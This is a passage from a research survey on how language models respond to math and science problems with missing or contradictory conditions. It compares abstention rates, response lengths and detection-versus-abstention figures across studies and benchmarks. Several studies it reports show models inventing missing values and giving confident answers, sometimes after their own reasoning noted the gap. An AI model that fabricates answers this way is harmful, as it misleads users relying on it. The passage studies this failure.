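o3-mini and GPT-4o answered "unsolvable" more often than the judge found that their reasoning had identified the problem's flaw, so some of these answers must have come with a wrong reason or none. For o3-mini, part of the gap may exist because OpenAI doesn't show users the model's full reasoning trace.

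Even with permission, most of the failures remained for some models. DeepSeek-R1 still didn't respond "unsolvable" or "I don't know" to 43% of the unsolvable problems, and the figure was 60% for GPT-4o and 70% for o3-mini. The objection can explain at most a little over half of DeepSeek-R1's failures and less than a third of o3-mini's. It also can't explain the failures that Liu and colleagues and Ouyang measured, because their prompts already told the models what to write when information was missing. Liu and colleagues also forbade additional assumptions, but Qwen3-14B still answered about 17% of the unanswerable problems.

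A broader version of the objection is more plausible. In Ouyang's test, o3-mini was allowed to answer "unknown", but it still made an assumption and justified it by what is common "in these puzzles". A few worked examples nearly eliminated the behaviour. The model seems to have followed a convention about puzzles that a single sentence of permission wasn't enough to override. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o, which kept fabricating answers after seeing the examples.

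The wording that permits a model to call a problem unsolvable may matter most for small models. Xue and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B hardly ever did so (0.3%), even when the prompt allowed it, and concluded that small models barely benefit from the permission. But under Liu and colleagues' stricter instructions, the same model abstained on 21% of the SUM problems and 48% of the UMWP problems. The two studies used different problems, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. Still, 0.3% seems too low as a general estimate of the model's ability to abstain.

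Outside mathematics, a single instruction can be far more effective. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small study of questions that reference material only partly covers, tested a one-sentence instruction to stay within the material. With it, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of unsupported claims about the uncovered parts fell from 71% to zero. This result may not carry over to missing premises, because checking whether a passage mentions a fact is much easier than working out whether a set of equations determines a number.

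### Missing conditions and conflicting ones

When allowed to say "unsolvable", the models that Xue and colleagues compared generally did worse on problems with a missing condition than on problems with a conflicting one. The researchers saw models make up the missing condition and then write long solutions based on it.

The difference seems to come from how missing and contradictory conditions affect a calculation. A model that uses both of two conflicting conditions will get incompatible results, whereas one that fills a gap with a plausible value usually gets a consistent solution, with no sign of an error in the later steps. The removals don't seem to have been better hidden than the contradictions, since the human experts rated 56% of the removals as requiring step-by-step reasoning to detect, compared with 59% of the contradictions.

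Xue and colleagues report that a model's success on unsolvable problems doesn't depend on how hard the original problems were. Their figures support this for o3-mini, which called between 25% and 33% of the problems from each of the four sources unsolvable, but not for two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1 called 39% of the problems made from the AIME unsolvable and 59% of those made from MATH. The instruct model DeepSeek-V3 did so for 18% and 42%. Harder mathematics seems to make flaws harder for these two models to find, or at least to report with confidence.

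However, noticing a missing condition doesn't depend only on being able to solve the original problem. DeepSeek-R1 solved only 41% of the intact university science problems from Minerva, yet called 59% of the broken versions unsolvable. A solver can sometimes see that a physics problem lacks a mass or a temperature without being able to do the rest of the calculation.

### Newer models

GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are now old, and later models do far better on ordinary mathematics. The research-level benchmark *Soohak*, from May 2026, includes a Refusal subset of 99 invalid problems, and no model in its main comparison averaged above 50% on them. Each model had three attempts at every problem, and the last column shows how many of the 99 it diagnosed correctly at least once.

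| Model | Average over three attempts | Correct at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 5.1% |

GLM-5's two scores are far apart because it often diagnosed a flaw on one attempt and answered the same problem on another. A user who asked once would have had about an even chance of being warned.

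Skill at research mathematics predicted these results poorly. On the valid problems in the benchmark's Challenge subset, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 30.4% and GLM-5 averaged 9.6%. More computation didn't reliably help. When GPT-OSS-120B used a higher reasoning setting and a much larger token budget, the share of Challenge problems it solved at least once rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, but the same measure for invalid problems fell from 60.6% to 55.6%.

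Mathematicians submitted the Refusal problems as ordinary problems for the benchmark, and reviewers rejected them because they contained contradictions, lacked an assumption or had more than one answer. The flaws are accidental, and a professional had overlooked many of them, so the set is more realistic than problems with a sentence removed. The results are also harder to interpret, because there is no intact version to show whether a model could have solved the problem, and a single score covers contradictions as well as missing assumptions. GPT-5's score of 43% therefore doesn't mean that it would make up a value for 57% of problems like Beth's cookies.

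*More Capable, Less Faithful* comes closer to simple deletions. In August 2026, it reran ReliableMath in English, French and Greek on newer open instruct models. Under the standard prompt, the two Qwen3 models called about a quarter of the unsolvable problems unsolvable, and the others, including Google's Gemma 4 31B, did so less often. Permission to call a problem unsolvable raised the rate sharply for every model. With that permission, however, the Gemma and Qwen3 models wrongly rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English.

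The most recent models do much better on at least one kind of flaw. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models in October on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and a version with a value or assumption that made the situation impossible. In one flawed version, the left end of a loaded beam must lift 3.49 mm off its bed, but the stated gauge reading puts it 2.84 mm lower than before. Every reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn that a problem might be flawed.

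OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 and Claude Opus 5 rejected 23. Some slightly older or smaller models rejected far fewer. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Mathematical ability explains only part of the difference, since Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 valid problems of the same kind, while GPT-5.5 solved only 16.

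GPT-OSS-120B came second on *Soohak*'s invalid problems. It rejected 10 of the 30 impossible mechanics problems, but it also rejected 14 of the 30 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other models rarely rejected valid problems.

Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did worse where the mathematics was easier, as o3-mini did with its restaurant prices. Together, they failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems in the main set, or 13%. On 20 simpler problems, each covering a single topic in mechanics, they failed in 23 of 60 cases, or 38%, though the two sets also contained different kinds of flaw.

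Wording also affected the results. Yang and Wang retested four models from one provider, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and an explanation. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

All of the flaws in this test are contradictions, which the models in ReliableMath identified more easily than missing conditions. A perfect score on problems about impossible beams therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would never invent a missing value, such as the price of an egg.

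## Longer reasoning when a premise is missing

Many reasoning models write more when a problem is missing a condition. Fan and colleagues measured this in April 2025. On their GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 3,246 tokens when a condition was missing and 1,226 when the problem was intact, while the instruct model GPT-4o averaged 202 and 212. DeepSeek-R1 still abstained less often than GPT-4o, on 16.5% of the incomplete problems compared with 46.9%.

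### Lengths and abstention rates

Fan's group tested five instruct models and seven reasoning models. They used no system prompt, so nothing warned the models that information might be missing. Response lengths include the reasoning trace and the final answer. To measure abstention, they had GPT-4o read the last two paragraphs of each response and decide whether the model explicitly said there that the conditions were insufficient. This check could miss a warning earlier in a long final answer.

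The table shows the GSM8K results for ten of the models, with the instruct models first.

| Model | Tokens, condition missing | Tokens, intact | Ratio | Abstained, condition missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 103 | 156 | 0.7 | 54.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 131 | 148 | 0.9 | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 202 | 212 | 1.0 | 46.9% |
| Phi-3 medium | 210 | 216 | 1.0 | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 219 | 246 | 0.9 | 44.0% |
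| o1 | 838 | 348 | 2.4 | 55.7% |
| o1-mini | 762 | 449 | 1.7 | 40.0% |
| o3-mini | 1,516 | 384 | 3.9 | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2,302 | 519 | 4.4 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,246 | 1,226 | 2.6 | 16.5% |

All five reasoning models in the table wrote much more when a condition was missing, and all five instruct models wrote slightly less. GPT-4o declined only 0.5% of the intact problems, so its higher abstention rate doesn't come from a general tendency to decline.

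The table leaves out the reasoning models s1.1-32B and QwQ-32B because Fan and colleagues list identical lengths for them on intact problems, 1,896 tokens on GSM8K and 5,037 on MATH. Two different models are unlikely to match exactly on both sets, and the group's separate word counts for the intact GSM8K problems differ between them, so the lengths for at least one model are probably a copying mistake. The s1.1-32B figures are more doubtful because the group elsewhere mentions about 1,800 tokens for QwQ-32B. Both models clearly wrote more when a condition was missing, with the number of paragraphs per response rising from 29 to 80 for s1.1-32B and from 39 to 98 for QwQ-32B.

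On the competition problems from MATH, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 7,268 tokens when a condition was missing and 3,200 when the problems were intact. It abstained on 3.8% of the incomplete problems, apparently two of 52, while o1 abstained on 16 and GPT-4o on 8. Gemma 2 27B abstained on 20, but it also declined 6 of the intact problems, so part of its score reflects a general tendency to decline competition problems.

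The formulas and swapped questions show how long a response to an obvious gap can be, though they can't show growth in length. On formulas with undefined symbols, GPT-4o wrote an average of 338 tokens and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote 12,911. When Fan's group asked DeepSeek-R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens over several minutes and answered 2. The swapped questions were easier to reject. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84.3% of them, though it used about 2,000 tokens on each.

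### What the extra text contains

Fan and colleagues counted words that often mark a change of direction to see what fills the longer traces. The table gives the average counts for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K. The last two columns divide these averages by response length, since a longer text contains more of almost any word.

| Word | Per response, intact | Per response, missing | Per 1,000 tokens, intact | Per 1,000 tokens, missing |
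|---|---|---|---|---|
| perhaps, maybe, might | 4.3 | 44.7 | 3.5 | 13.8 |
| alternatively | 1.7 | 16.9 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| but | 7.3 | 49.4 | 6.0 | 15.2 |
| wait | 3.5 | 14.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| check | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

For the same amount of text, DeepSeek-R1 used speculative words about four times as often when a premise was missing, and it used "check" less often. The extra text therefore differed from what DeepSeek-R1 writes about intact problems, and the model seems to have spent much of it trying out assumptions. GPT-4o used almost none of these words on either kind of problem.

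Fan's group take the words as signs of self-doubt, but a model may also use them out of habit. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) tested this on a small distilled DeepSeek model by making words such as "wait", "maybe" and "but" less probable. The model's accuracy on MATH hardly changed, and its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. On solvable problems, at least, the model did not need most of the passages that these words introduce.

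Repetition gives a second measure. Fan and colleagues split the traces of s1.1-32B into steps at each paragraph break and used a small embedding model to turn each step into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. The similarity of two steps with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between steps was 0.50 for incomplete problems and 0.45 for intact ones.

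The difference is small, and the two groups of traces aren't quite comparable because the calculation included only responses with more than 50 steps. Responses that long are normal for s1.1-32B when a condition is missing but unusual when the problem is intact. The intact problems that produced them were probably hard for the model, so the comparison may understate how much a typical incomplete problem increases repetition.

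Fan and colleagues also point out that similarity varied less across pairs of steps when a condition was missing, with a variance of 0.0008 compared with 0.0079. This is weaker evidence because they averaged each pair's similarity over all the responses in the set, and an average over more responses varies less by chance. The incomplete problems presumably supplied many more long responses, so their variance would be lower even if the text were no more repetitive.

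The group marked five patterns in a single trace from s1.1-32B. The model went back to the question, recalled background knowledge, proposed assumptions, expressed doubt about its reasoning and paused to check earlier steps. They didn't count how often each pattern occurs elsewhere, but the other traces they print are similar. In the problem about Kyle's $19.50 book, DeepSeek-R1 reread the question, recalled that old bestsellers are often discounted, considered sales tax, and suggested that an earlier question in the same set might have given the discount. Given ((γ)) + Ξ, s1.1-32B counted the five letters in "gamma", noted that Xi is the 14th letter of the Greek alphabet and considered answering 19. It later narrowed the choice to 17 or 63.

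Much of this reasoning is guesswork about what the question's writer meant. The guessing makes some sense, since a real question may well have lost its context, but it can only produce possible values for the missing one, and the problem gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Ordinary overthinking

Reasoning models also write too much on easy problems with no missing premise. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines overthinking as producing extra thought tokens that don't improve performance. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of the field, responses to trivial problems can be tens or hundreds of times as long as those of models without reasoning training.

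The GSM8K figures allow a rough separation of ordinary overthinking from the effect of a missing premise. On intact problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,014 more tokens than GPT-4o. Fan and colleagues describe the accuracy gain across the reasoning models as slight, so most of that extra length is ordinary overthinking. Removing a condition lengthened DeepSeek-R1's average response by another 2,020 tokens and shortened GPT-4o's by 10.

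Some of those 2,020 tokens may have little to do with missing premises, because reasoning models tend to write more whenever they are failing. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, models of various sizes and from various developers generally used more tokens on the questions they answered incorrectly. In *OckBench* (2025), which measures how efficiently models reason, token use on rarely solved problems was highly variable and often large. A model can usually solve a GSM8K problem, so comparing the broken version with its seed also compares failure with success. A useful test would compare the incomplete problems with intact ones of similar length that the same model gets wrong. If the responses to both were equally long, the missing premise would matter mainly because it guarantees failure.

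Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation of overthinking in *The First Impression Problem*. They argue that a model forms a rough guess at the answer as soon as it reads a question, often without writing it down, and keeps reconsidering if its later reasoning conflicts with that guess. In their experiments, removing the question from the model's input partway through reduced redundant reasoning, and planting a guess also affected how much the model overthought. They found signs that looking back at the question revives the guess.

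This could explain why models return to the question so often in their traces about incomplete problems. A model might have a rough estimate of what Kyle's book should have cost but no calculation to support it. But this explanation is a conjecture for missing premises, since Dang and colleagues demonstrated the effect on complex reasoning tasks in general, not on pairs of intact and incomplete problems.

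### Does more thinking help?

Fan and colleagues argue that responses get longer when a premise is missing, but that the extra thinking is wasted because it doesn't make the models abstain more. They say this contradicts the "test-time scaling law", the expectation that a model does better when it writes more before answering. They also conclude that reasoning models lack critical thinking.

The reasoning models they tested clearly wrote longer responses when a condition was missing. It is harder to tell from their figures whether longer thinking fails to increase abstention, because they compared different models, which also differ in size and training. The models with the longest responses abstained least on GSM8K. But o1 had the highest abstention rate in the table even though its responses grew from 348 to 838 tokens when a condition was missing, so a longer response evidently doesn't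 prevent a model from abstaining.

Cause and effect may also run in the opposite direction. A model can stop writing once it abstains, but otherwise it has to continue until it reaches an answer. Models that rarely abstain would then write more on average, even if the length of their reasoning had no effect on whether they abstained.

A better test is to vary how long one model reasons. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) did this by interrupting s1.1-32B at various points between 512 and 4,096 tokens and making it give a final answer. With more tokens, the model solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of unanswerable problems made from GSM8K and fell on UMWP. A distilled DeepSeek model showed the same trend, but changing o1's reasoning-effort setting gave mixed results.

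This experiment supports Fan's group better than their own comparison does, at least for s1.1-32B. The UMWP result is more relevant to missing premises than the GSM8K result, even though UMWP includes other defects. This is because Kirichenko and colleagues made the GSM8K set by deleting everything before the final question, a much cruder edit than removing one condition. GPT-OSS-120B's slightly lower score on *Soohak*'s invalid problems at a higher reasoning setting is also consistent with the claim by Fan's group.

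Some of the extra thinking may be useful, because a model can't predict that a search will fail and some gaps take work to find. A good response to the school problem without its ratio might be about as long as a solution to the complete problem, but one sentence is enough for "What is the value of a?"

A search for an answer that doesn't exist also has no natural end. Suppose that a model works in rounds, and that in each round it has a probability p of finding an answer that passes its own checks and a probability q of giving up. The average number of rounds is then

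1 / (p + q).

If p is 0.3 and q is 0.1, the model stops after 2.5 rounds on average. Removing a necessary condition reduces p to zero, and the average rises to 10 rounds. The response becomes four times as long, although the model's chance of giving up in each round hasn't changed. Real models can also stop by accepting an invented value, which would make the response shorter but worse.

In this simple picture, the model's fault is that q stays low however long the search has failed. This is serious if the model has already raised the possibility of missing information in its trace, as it often had in Fan's experiments. But the growth in length alone doesn't show that the model has become confused or lost an ability it has on intact problems.

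More recent models don't always search longer when they are less likely to succeed. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports token use on problems at four levels of difficulty, the lowest of which is used for calibration. In failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens at the lowest level and 73,900 at the highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 31,300 to 19,900, and DeepSeek V4 Pro also used fewer tokens at the highest level. The suggested explanation is that the models abandon lines of reasoning sooner on the hardest problems. However, these problems are difficult rather than incomplete.

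The claimed contradiction with test-time scaling is the weakest part of the argument, because the evidence for scaling comes from problems that have answers. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on tasks of adjustable size. With reasoning, the model was nearly perfect, and on the harder tasks its token use grew in proportion to the size of the problem. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing. More tokens helped there because the answer followed from the input. Extra reasoning could still help a model notice that a premise is missing, but that is a different benefit, which the scaling results don't establish. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* notes that even on solvable problems, accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

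### Responses that hit a limit

Average lengths also depend on how researchers treat responses cut off at a token limit. Suppose that 90 responses take 2,000 tokens each and 10 would take 30,000 each. Without a limit, the average would be 4,800. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the average is 2,800 if researchers include the cut-off responses. If they discard them, the average is 2,000 and shows none of the increase in length.

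A token limit has little effect when few responses reach it. The supplement to *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) covers 278,700 responses to ordinary MATH problems, of which only 3.4% reached a limit of 4,096 tokens. The share can be far higher on incomplete problems. More than half of the responses from two small distilled models to SUM's unanswerable problems reached the 10,000-token limit set by Liu and colleagues.

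Discarding such responses lowers the average and can also change the mix of items left to analyze. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, two Qwen3.5 models lost up to 99% of their responses in some conditions to the token limit and repetition loops. The remaining responses were mostly to easier items. In a test of missing premises, the same practice would remove the worst cases of overthinking and probably make models look better at abstaining, since a model that abstains promptly always finishes. Fan and colleagues don't state a limit for their own experiments, so it is unclear whether one affected their longest averages.

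### Newer open models

Later studies found smaller increases in length, particularly in newer models. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open reasoning models on problems from Fan's collection and four other sets, which include medical and history questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote an average of 2,606 tokens when information was missing and 1,687 when the question was well-defined, an increase of 54%. For the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the averages were 2,839 and 2,659, an increase of 7%.

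The newer model abstained only slightly more often, on 21.1% of the questions with missing information compared with 18.6% for the distilled model. The ratio fell mainly because Qwen3 wrote so much about well-defined questions. A small increase can therefore mean that a model overthinks every question, including well-defined ones, so the ratio is informative only alongside the lengths. The averages also don't come from matched pairs, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than 7%.

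*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with instruct versions of the same models. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters and included Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. Each answered 500 questions based on QuestBench's grade-school problems and 500 from *AbstentionBench*, which also covers false assumptions, matters of opinion and questions with no known answer. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to stop reasoning immediately if they noticed this.

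Despite the warning, the reasoning models' traces were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. The statistical analysis gave an 85% probability that they were longer, which is suggestive but well short of the usual 95%. This analysis compared average lengths without matching them by model, so large differences between models could have hidden a consistent increase within each. The difference was clearer for the four small models that Tsvilodub and colleagues later trained to stop sooner. Before that training, these models averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones, an increase of about 20%.

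The instruct versions showed no credible difference in length, but the estimate was too uncertain to establish that instruct models write equally long responses to both kinds of question. The 95% interval ran from about 760 tokens in one direction to 710 in the other, a range several times the length of a whole GPT-4o response in Fan's GSM8K test.

The accuracy results are firmer. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly, and the instruct versions were better at abstaining, mainly because of four of the six pairs. Tsvilodub's group attributes the change to reasoning training. That is plausible, but the gap between the two scores also widens when a model gets better at answerable questions, even if it abstains as often as before.

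These figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. The studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, whereas GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected every impossible mechanics problem in Yang and Wang's test. The results of that test don't include how much the models wrote about a missing premise.

### How long people take

Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave some of the same questions to people. They recruited 126 English speakers online and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. The 24 questions were split equally between mathematical and common-sense, and between answerable and unanswerable. Each participant saw six questions. For each one, they first chose "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", and then typed either the answer or an explanation of what was missing. Participants earned points towards a small bonus, and some questions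 were worth more points than others.

Participants recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, but they were better at recognising answerable ones, especially in mathematics. They didn't take credibly longer over either kind. If the reported estimate is read as the difference between the two kinds, answerable questions took about 3% longer, with a 95% interval from 13% shorter to 21% longer. The study was too small to show that the times were equal, but it makes an effect as large as DeepSeek-R1's very unlikely for these participants. That model's responses to GSM8K problems grew by 165% when a premise was missing.

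On the mathematical questions, people were if anything quicker when information was missing. Answerable questions took about 14% longer, though the interval just reached zero, and hard answerable questions took about 39% longer than unanswerable ones. This fits the idea that people stop when they find a gap. They may also have had less to read, because deleting a condition shortens the problem. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between item length and people's response time, so the analysis removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. Tsvilodub and colleagues adjusted for length when they studied difficulty but not in their main comparison.

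Seconds and tokens also measure different things. A person's response time includes reading, typing and distraction, while a model's token count leaves out the work of processing the question. The experiment also wouldn't show what participants considered but didn't write down. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls token count a coarse measure of computation even for models, because some tokens may take more internal work than others. So it makes no sense to ask whether 1,261 tokens is more effort than a minute of human thought. Comparing each group's increase from answerable to unanswerable questions doesn't require a common unit, but it still assumes that seconds and tokens each rise steadily with effort.

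Models and people also guessed differently. In a limited reading of the traces, Tsvilodub's group noticed that models tended to estimate missing numbers, for example by assuming a typical number of students for a campus. People were more likely to fill a gap from their own circumstances, and might answer "Who is the prime minister?" with the leader of the country they lived in.

Before they began, the participants had also read that some tasks had no definitive answer and had seen an example. The Spanish pupils received no such hint before working out how much money Ana had. The response times therefore apply to adults who are looking for gaps. People who don't expect a gap might take longer, or might never notice it and answer just as quickly.

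## Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Within four paragraphs, DeepSeek-R1 found what was wrong with the problem about Kyle's $19.50 book. It wrote that without a discount or some similar fact, "it's impossible to determine the original price". In the next paragraph it proposed a discount of 25% anyway. Fan and colleagues conclude from traces like this one that reasoning models can tell when a premise is missing but don't "dare" to abstain. Liu and colleagues make a similar claim in their title, which describes answering the unanswerable as erring "knowingly".

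These conclusions treat several claims as one, though they need different evidence. For example, a model may write in its trace that information may be missing, and its internal activity may differ between incomplete and well-defined problems. Both could be true even if the model doesn't know the problem is unsolvable.

### Doubts in the reasoning trace

To measure how often models express doubt, Fan's group split each response into steps at the paragraph breaks and had GPT-4o check each step. A response counted as expressing doubt if at least one step raised the possibility that the problem couldn't be solved as stated. On the GSM8K problems with a missing condition, 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained such a step. The first one came at about step 2 on average, in responses that averaged 54 steps. Yet the model abstained on only 16.5% of the problems. All of s1.1-32B's responses contained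 such a step, and it abstained on 16.0% of the problems.

Fan and colleagues gave GPT-4o each paragraph without the problem it came from, and they ran every check three times because its verdicts were unstable. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2% of paragraphs at random, it would flag at least one paragraph in about 66% of 54-step responses (1 − 0.98⁵⁴). But random errors would be scattered through the response, so they can't explain why the first suspicion came so early. The traces that Fan and colleagues print also contain real doubts near the beginning.

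The bigger weakness is that the group reports no suspicion rate for intact problems. Reasoning models often raise questions in passing. Given the intact problem about Beth's cookies, a model might raise the possibility that Beth eats some before sharing, then conclude that it doesn't matter. A judge could easily count that as suspicion.

This matters because a doubt is only informative if it is rarer when nothing is wrong. Suppose that one in 100 of the problems a model meets lacks a premise, and that the model voices suspicion about 95% of those. If it also voices suspicion about half of the intact problems, the probability that a suspicious-looking problem is really incomplete is

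(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 2%,

and the model is right to carry on. If it voices suspicion about only 1% of the intact problems, the probability is about 49%, and carrying on is much harder to defend. The published figures fit either case.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for the first mention of missing information, and found it within roughly the first quarter of the trace on unanswerable questions. Their judge classified sentences one at a time, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on more than 700 hand-labelled sentences. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on sentences that mention missing information and on sentences that don't. If the judge wrongly flagged 13% of the sentences that don't, it would report a first mention after about eight sentences even in a trace that never mentions missing information. The prompt had also warned the models that information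 might be missing, which alone gave them a reason to mention it early.

Some evidence of how models treat sound questions comes from outside mathematics. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) used real questions from an internet forum, some of which rested on a false assumption. A model told to check the assumptions challenged sound and false ones alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Models are far more selective in their final answers to math problems. The reasoning models that Fan's group tested declined at most 1.4% of the intact GSM8K problems. But that figure excludes doubts that a model raised and then dropped, which are the ones in question here.

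### From detection to abstention

Gu and colleagues introduced three measures that separate noticing a gap from acting on it. All three apply to questions with insufficient information:

- The detection rate (DR) is the share of responses in which the model recognises, in its reasoning, that information is missing.
- The overall abstention rate (OAR) is the share in which the final answer abstains.
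- Abstention given detection (A@D) is the number of responses that both detect and abstain, divided by the number that detect.

In their tables, they estimate the last of these as OAR/DR, which is correct only if every response that abstains has also detected the gap. Five annotators checked 200 randomly chosen abstentions and found that all 200 had detected it, so the assumption seems safe for these models.

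One of the two models was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking (Qwen3-Thinking). Plain reinforcement finetuning rewarded it for abstaining on incomplete questions and for answering the others correctly. After this training, it detected missing information in 77.8% of responses and abstained in 63.6%. If every response that abstained had also detected the gap, then A@D, the share of detecting responses that abstained, is 63.6/77.8, or about 82%. Without that assumption, as few as 41.4% of responses could have done both (77.8 + 63.6 − 100), and A@D could be as low as 53%.

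Those figures come from the paper's text, but its tables give a detection rate of 69.4% for the same model, which makes A@D about 92%. The trained model therefore noticed the gap but failed to abstain on either 14% of questions, based on the text, or 6%, based on the tables.

The table below divides responses to incomplete questions into three outcomes. It assumes that the model detected the missing condition whenever it abstained. The figures for Qwen3-Thinking after finetuning come from the text.

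| Study and model | Not detected | Detected, no abstention | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues: DeepSeek-R1 | 4.5% | 79.0% | 16.5% |
| Fan and colleagues: s1.1-32B | 0.0% | 84.0% | 16.0% |
| Fan and colleagues: R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16.7% | 58.7% | 24.6% |
| Gu and colleagues: R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| Gu and colleagues: Qwen3-Thinking | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
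| Gu and colleagues: R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, finetuned | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| Gu and colleagues: Qwen3-Thinking, finetuned | 22.2% | 14.2% | 63.6% |

The two studies differ widely in how often failing models had detected the gap. Fan found that almost all of DeepSeek-R1's failures came after its output had expressed suspicion about the problem. Gu found that about two thirds of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's failures, and 60% of Qwen3-Thinking's before finetuning, came from not detecting the gap at all.

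The judges probably account for much of the disagreement, although the models and questions also differ, and Gu's set includes medicine and history. Fan's judge needed only one paragraph expressing doubt to count the gap as noticed. Gu's judge read the question and the whole response, then decided whether the model had detected the missing conditions. Human annotators agreed with it on about 96% of 300 responses. Gu's detection rate is therefore the better measure of recognising a gap, although it has the same limitation as Fan's. Gu's instructions told the judge that the question lacked information, so they would not work for well-defined questions, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

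One of Gu's examples is a problem about the probability that all three distances between some points are less than the radius of a circle, with no information about how the points are chosen. Before finetuning, the model missed the gap completely, adopted the usual contest set-up and started calculating. The authors found that its uncertainty about each next token was low through much of the opening, where the model was making its assumptions. They suggest that it had seen many similar problems and filled in the missing condition from habit.

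When a model does notice the gap, getting it to abstain seems easy. Gu's group also tried a prompt that told the untrained models to check first whether any information was missing and to say so if it was. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the prompt raised detection from 45.3% to 56.5% but had a larger effect on abstention after detection (A@D), which rose from 41% to 93%.

### Interrupting the trace

Liu and colleagues tested what a model would have answered earlier in its reasoning, using responses that had failed on SUM's unanswerable problems. They stopped responses that ended in a made-up answer at paragraph breaks, and those that ran out of tokens at the places where the model wrote "wait". At each point they made the model give its final answer immediately, and separately asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable.

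When interrupted, the models correctly abstained in more than half of the responses that ran out of tokens. They also did so in a smaller but notable share of the responses with made-up answers, and this share grew with model size. In both groups, the models gave a correct explanation for a high percentage of the problems.

An "I don't know" halfway through a calculation is ambiguous, because someone halfway through a solvable problem doesn't know the answer yet either. The researchers asked for explanations partly because a model might produce such a short reply by chance. But asking why a problem is unanswerable tells the model that it is, and the model may find the gap only after that hint. A fair control would ask models the same question while they work on well-defined problems and count how often they invent a defect, but the paper doesn't report one.

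Indirect evidence suggests that interrupted models don't say "I don't know" to everything. In one variant of their remedy, Liu's group used that reply as a signal to steer the model towards abstaining. Accuracy on SUM's answerable problems fell by 0.7 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. It would probably have fallen further if the models had said "I don't know" while working on most of these problems, although a model wrongly steered towards abstaining could still answer correctly.

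The group also measured how confident the models were in abstaining. If the reply has n tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the model's most likely token at position i, the confidence score is

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities. The average for "I don't know" was lower in responses that ended in a made-up answer or ran out of tokens than in those that ended in a correct abstention. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model may recognise an unanswerable problem but lack the confidence to act on it.

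This score can hide how close the decision was. Suppose the reply has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99. The model had only an even chance of starting the reply, but C is 0.83 because the remaining tokens were almost certain once it had started. The probability of the first token would be a better measure. The comparison is also partly circular. A model that gives abstention a higher probability during its reasoning will naturally abstain more often at the end, so the lower scores describe the failure more than they explain it.

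### What a probe can pick up

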